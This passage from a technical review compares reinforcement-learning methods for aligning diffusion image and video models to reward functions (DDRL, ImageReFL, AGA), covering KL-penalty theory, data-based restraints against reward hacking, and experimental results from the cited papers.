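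Despite the real images, training on ImageReward made the skin tones of generated people less evenly distributed, increasing their distance from an even split from 0.567 to 0.659. Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate reward for even distribution, which reduced the distance to 0.499 and kept most of the gain in ImageReward.

### Why measure drift on data

A reverse KL penalty compares the trained model's predictions with the base model's on noisy images that the trained model produces during generation. As the reward changes the trained model, these images become unlike any in the base model's training data. Ye and colleagues argue that the base model's predictions are then unreliable, which makes the penalty unreliable too, and that small shifts at each step add up over a whole trajectory. In one video run, they raised the penalty to ten times its usual strength. The KL divergence levelled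 off midway through training, but the videos later developed noise textures.

Another possible explanation for this result is that the measured divergence was correct but large enough to allow visible damage. Passaro and colleagues point out that, for a sampler with Gaussian steps, a suitably weighted version of the penalty is an upper bound on the reverse KL between the two models' images. The bound holds even where the base model predicts badly, because it concerns what the base model's sampler would produce. Under either explanation, the penalty contains no information about real videos beyond what the base model learned.

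The diffusion loss on a dataset doesn't use the base model, because its target is the noise added to the data. Its noisy samples also stay in the same region throughout training, however far the reward moves the model.

### One update

In the video experiments, a DDRL update works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt and a video from the dataset that belongs to it.
2. Generate eight videos for the prompt and score them. Compute each one's advantage as in GRPO, then divide it by β = 0.01.
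3. At ten of the twenty sampling steps, compute the diffusion loss on the dataset video with fresh noise, and subtract each generated video's advantage times the log-probability of its step.
4. Change the weights to lower the total.

The program needs neither the base model nor an old copy of the trained model in memory. The diffusion loss doubles the number of network runs in the training step, from 80 to 160 per prompt. Computing it once per generated video instead of at all ten steps lowers this to 88. The reward from this second version was slightly higher for text-to-video (0.636 against 0.627 after 256 updates) but clearly lower for image-to-video (0.143 against 0.180), though Ye and colleagues describe it as equally effective.

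### The theorem and the missing transform

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing the reverse KL penalty with the forward KL changes which family of distributions is optimal. The usual intuition that a forward KL covers every peak of the target does not necessarily hold in reinforcement learning.

Ye and colleagues recover the tilted distribution by transforming the reward. In the notation used for the tilted distribution, with p now the distribution of the dataset, their objective is to maximise

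average over q of [ −Z · exp(−r(x)/τ) ] − KL(p ‖ q)

The transformed reward still increases with r, but it never rises above zero. Moving a little probability to an image x changes the objective at the rate

−Z · exp(−r(x)/τ) + p(x)/q(x)

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every image. Setting the rate to zero gives the tilted distribution, q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/τ)/Z, which already sums to one. The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. Replacing the KL divergence with the diffusion loss leaves this maximum unchanged, provided each noise level has the right weight.

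In the three-image example at temperature 1, Z = 2.38, so the transformed rewards of A, B and C are −2.38, −0.88 and −0.12. Dividing the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 by the absolute values of these rewards gives the correct shares.

The implementation drops the transform, as NVIDIA also explains on the project's website, to keep its training rewards comparable with those of other methods. It also drops the weights on the noise levels. With the plain reward, the same calculation gives

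q(x) = p(x) / (c − r(x)/τ)

where c is the number that makes the shares sum to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this formula in its analysis of why a forward KL penalty fails to prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy. In the three-image example, c is about 3.08 at temperature 1.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
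| Transformed reward, temperature 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Plain reward, temperature 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Transformed reward, temperature 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Plain reward, temperature 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

At temperature 1, the plain reward gives image C far too large a share. At 0.5, it gives C too small a share, because the shares of low-reward images shrink roughly in proportion to the temperature instead of exponentially. This slower decline may help preserve variety when the alignment is strong.

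The difference matters more for images that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives a broken image a reward of 20, as in the earlier example, but the image never occurs in the dataset. Under the theorem's objective, its best share is exactly zero, because its transformed reward is negative and generating it doesn't improve the KL term. With the plain reward at temperature 1, its best share is 95%. The forward KL penalizes the model only for giving too little probability to the other three images, and that penalty of about 3.0 is much smaller than the gain in average reward, which rises from 0.4 to 19.0.

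Normalising the rewards partly makes up for the missing ceiling. In a group of eight, no image's advantage can exceed about 2.65 before the division by β, however high its reward. But an advantage also depends on the other images in the group, so neither formula describes exactly where the real algorithm ends up. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why DDRL resists reward hacking in practice, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

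### Video results

Ye and colleagues trained the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video model for realistic physical scenes. To restrain reward hacking, they used the curated videos on which NVIDIA had already fine-tuned the model. One of the two rewards, VideoAlign, averages scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality.

Ye and colleagues stopped every method at 128 updates for the main comparison because Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO had lost to the base model in votes after 256. They also spent more than 15% of the computing on finding good settings for these two competitors. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model with VideoAlign. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

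| Method | Text-to-video reward | DDRL's lead in votes | Image-to-video reward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 22.9 | 0.079 | 4.2 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 | 0.069 | 13.0 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 | 0.254 | 6.4 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.177 | – |

DanceGRPO had the highest reward in both settings, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. The separate scores may explain this preference. In text-to-video, DanceGRPO raised visual quality from −0.01 to 0.49 and motion quality from −0.45 to 0.16, but text alignment fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL improved all three, with text alignment reaching 1.76. When scores are averaged, a large gain in one can hide a loss in another.

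Voters compared each method only with DDRL. In text-to-video, the base model lost to DDRL by a wider margin than DanceGRPO did, so DanceGRPO may still have been an improvement over the base model after 128 updates, though apparently not in image-to-video.

DDRL led in all 24 combinations of model size, reward, setting and competitor. If the roughly 9,600 votes were spread evenly, each combination got 400, and a lead of less than about ten points in any one of them could be chance. Most of the leads were smaller than that, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 24. A bigger concern is that half of the voters co-wrote the paper. They voted blind, but someone who has spent months looking at these videos may recognise a method's style.

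DDRL's leads were generally smaller with the 14-billion-parameter model, which Ye and colleagues trained at a lower learning rate to keep the competing methods from breaking down. With this model, DDRL also had the highest VideoAlign reward in text-to-video, at 0.555, compared with 0.494 for DanceGRPO and 0.476 for Flow-GRPO.

Doubling the smaller model's training to 256 updates raised DDRL's text-to-video reward from 0.604 to 0.627, and further votes showed no loss of preference. This is the clearest evidence for the restraint, because the two competitors had fallen below the base model by that point. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the diffusion loss, because the methods also differed in how many sampling steps they used and trained on, and Flow-GRPO, unlike DDRL, used classifier-free guidance during training. Running DDRL without the diffusion loss would have been a cleaner test.

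DDRL may be able to replace supervised fine-tuning, because both use the diffusion loss. Ye and colleagues compared applying DDRL directly to a pretrained model with applying it after 20,000 rounds of fine-tuning. The rewards were similar, and the final diffusion losses were 0.119 and 0.121. Applying DDRL directly avoided the 20,000 rounds, but in both cases generating videos took most of the computing in the reinforcement-learning stage.

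A rise in the diffusion loss can also be a sign of reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that when a checkpoint's loss had risen by more than 10%, most of its outputs were hacked. They don't consider this a reliable detector, but it takes little compute and doesn't need another reward model.

### Real data or off-policy data

The video experiments used real videos, so the benefit could come from their realism or from measuring drift on samples the trained model didn't produce. In a second experiment without real data, Ye and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on the text-rendering check, using images generated in advance by the base model as the restraint. Many of these images misspell the requested text, but their backgrounds show what the base model's ordinary pictures look like. The checkpoints in the table had similar text accuracy.

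| Method | Text rendering | CLIP score | PickScore (rescaled) | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
| DDRL, synthetic images | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | – |

DDRL gave up about two points of text accuracy and kept the other scores at the base model's level. The competitors tended to produce simplified pictures with large, centred lettering. DDRL achieved its 22-point lead over Flow-GRPO using off-policy samples and no real images in the alignment stage, so realism in the data can't explain the lead.

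A reverse KL penalty may not always do worse. In the GARDO experiments, an ordinary KL penalty on the same model and task left PickScore slightly above the base model's. The strength of the penalty and the choice of checkpoint may therefore partly explain Flow-GRPO's poor results here.

Real data should still help with faults that the base model already has, such as malformed hands. Synthetic images used as a restraint contain the same faults, and the diffusion loss trains the model to keep producing those faults. The text-rendering test couldn't reveal this because it measured success by closeness to the base model's style and quality.

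No published study compares real and synthetic images as the restraint with the same model, reward and training budget. Ye and colleagues used real data for video and synthetic data for images, so their two experiments differ in almost everything else too. The nearest direct comparison, *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025), concerns a different task. It trains a loss that steers FLUX.1-schnell during image generation. On a test of spatial positions, the loss scored 0.365 when trained on real images alone, 0.373 with synthetic images alone and 0.57 with both. The real images were more natural but cluttered, and the synthetic ones were closer to what the model processes during generation. Such a mixture might also help restrain drift, but nobody has tested that.

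The images used to restrain reward hacking can also come from a different generator. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image and used them to correct the reward instead of adding a diffusion loss. If Stable Diffusion 3's images earned a higher average reward than the references during training, the researchers took this as a sign of hacking and retrained the reward model to tell the two sets apart.

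A rule-based text check can't be retrained, so Mao and colleagues combined it with a reward for similarity to the references. People preferred the resulting images to Flow-GRPO's on aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. Such references are synthetic but need not share the base model's faults, so their quality and their distance from the base model probably matter more than whether they are real or synthetic.

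### Photographs as starting points

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) uses real photographs in the reward step. It takes a captioned photograph from COCO, adds noise up to an intermediate level, and has the model denoise it from there, whereas ordinary ReFL starts from pure noise. The model therefore learns to improve an existing layout and has no opportunity to change the early steps of generation.

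Training on this reward alone led to severe overfitting, even though it started from photographs. Sorokin and colleagues therefore added the diffusion loss on the same photographs and made every fourth update an ordinary ReFL update. To generate images with the finished system, they used the base model for the first 30 of 40 steps with SD1.5, or the first 35 with SDXL, and the fine-tuned model for the rest.

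They also applied a handover to ordinary ReFL, after 10 steps for SD1.5 and 20 for SDXL, to separate the effect of this handover from that of the photographs. The table shows results with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt, and FID compares the generated images with COCO photographs.

| Model | Method | HPSv2.1 (reward) | ImageReward | Diversity | FID |
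|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.163 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| | ReFL with Annealed Importance Guidance | 36.07 | 1.024 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
| | ReFL with handover | 36.83 | 1.070 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.178 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| | ReFL with Annealed Importance Guidance | 37.48 | 1.295 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| | ReFL with handover | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
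| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

The handover alone, which uses no photographs, recovered at least as much diversity as ImageReFL did. ImageReFL's advantage was a higher ImageReward score with the fine-tuned model running for only 5 or 10 steps. Its training seems to make the late steps more effective, so the base model can determine the layout for longer. Noised samples from the base model might serve as starting points just as well, but Sorokin and colleagues didn't try them.

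Twenty people cast 4,800 votes on diversity, agreement with the prompt and attractiveness. Against ordinary ReFL, ImageReFL won between 68.5% and 77.3% of the diversity votes across the four combinations of two models and two rewards. It also won at least 68.8% of the attractiveness votes in three of the four, but 45.9% for SD1.5 trained on HPSv2.1. The main practical drawback of ImageReFL is that generation requires two sets of weights.

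### When an anchor shifts the target

A restraint can keep training stable while the model still learns the wrong thing. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *When Anchors Shift the Target* to Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), DiffusionNFT, AWM and other methods that train on noised copies of the model's own images. The anchors they criticise are predictions from a slowly updated copy of the model, so their argument doesn't directly concern datasets.

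In these methods, an image with a positive advantage supplies a velocity u for the model to imitate. An image with a negative advantage supplies a velocity to move away from, and a plain squared error then pushes harder the further the model has already moved. To prevent runaway updates, the methods add a pull towards the copy's velocity, v_copy. If the advantage is a and the pull has weight ω, the best prediction for an image with a positive advantage is

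(a · u + ω · v_copy) / (a + ω)

With u = 1.4, v_copy = 1.0 and both weights at 0.5, the model's target is 1.2 instead of 1.4. Cao and colleagues prove that no linear function ω(a) can both stop the runaway pushes and leave every positive target unchanged.

Their remedy, Advantage-Gated Adaptation (AGA), anchors only images with negative advantages. For these images, the program computes the push at the copy's prediction and keeps it constant as the model moves. Images with positive advantages have no anchor, so their target stays at 1.4. The next table compares anchor rules on text rendering with SD3.5-M. The PickScore and ImageReward results use DrawBench prompts.

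| Anchor weight ω | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | Collapsed | – | – |
| 1 | 0.61 | 21.18 | −0.01 |
| −a | 0.34 | 18.76 | −1.74 |
| 0.1 − a | 0.94 | 22.05 | 0.67 |
| AGA | 0.94 | 22.23 | 0.83 |

A poorly chosen rule did great damage, but the best straight-line rule matched AGA on text accuracy and was only moderately worse on quality. The rule −a is the moving-anchor part of RAM. In the full comparison, RAM reached 0.93 on text rendering before its images deteriorated, whereas Bergmeister and colleagues reported 0.97 for their own implementation. The settings evidently affect the results, and some of AGA's advantage may depend on them.

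The formula also applies mathematically to a diffusion loss on data. If a generated image and a dataset image lead to the same noisy point, the model's best prediction there is a weighted average of the two velocities. The dataset's pull is permanent because the dataset is fixed, whereas the copy's pull disappears once the copy matches the model.

The tilted distribution is itself a compromise between the reward and the reference, so a permanent pull isn't necessarily an error. In theory, Ye and colleagues' exponential transform guarantees that training reaches the right compromise, but the algorithm they ran doesn't include it.

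Cao and colleagues use no data for long-term restraint, only a frozen base model with classifier-free guidance. On GenEval, this version of AGA scored 0.96, and its ImageReward was 0.97, slightly above the guided base model's 0.92. A version restrained by the unguided base model scored 0.94 on GenEval, but its ImageReward was only 0.54. The synthetic images in the DDRL experiment also came from the guided base model, at the same guidance strength of 4.5, so part of their value as a restraint may come from guidance.
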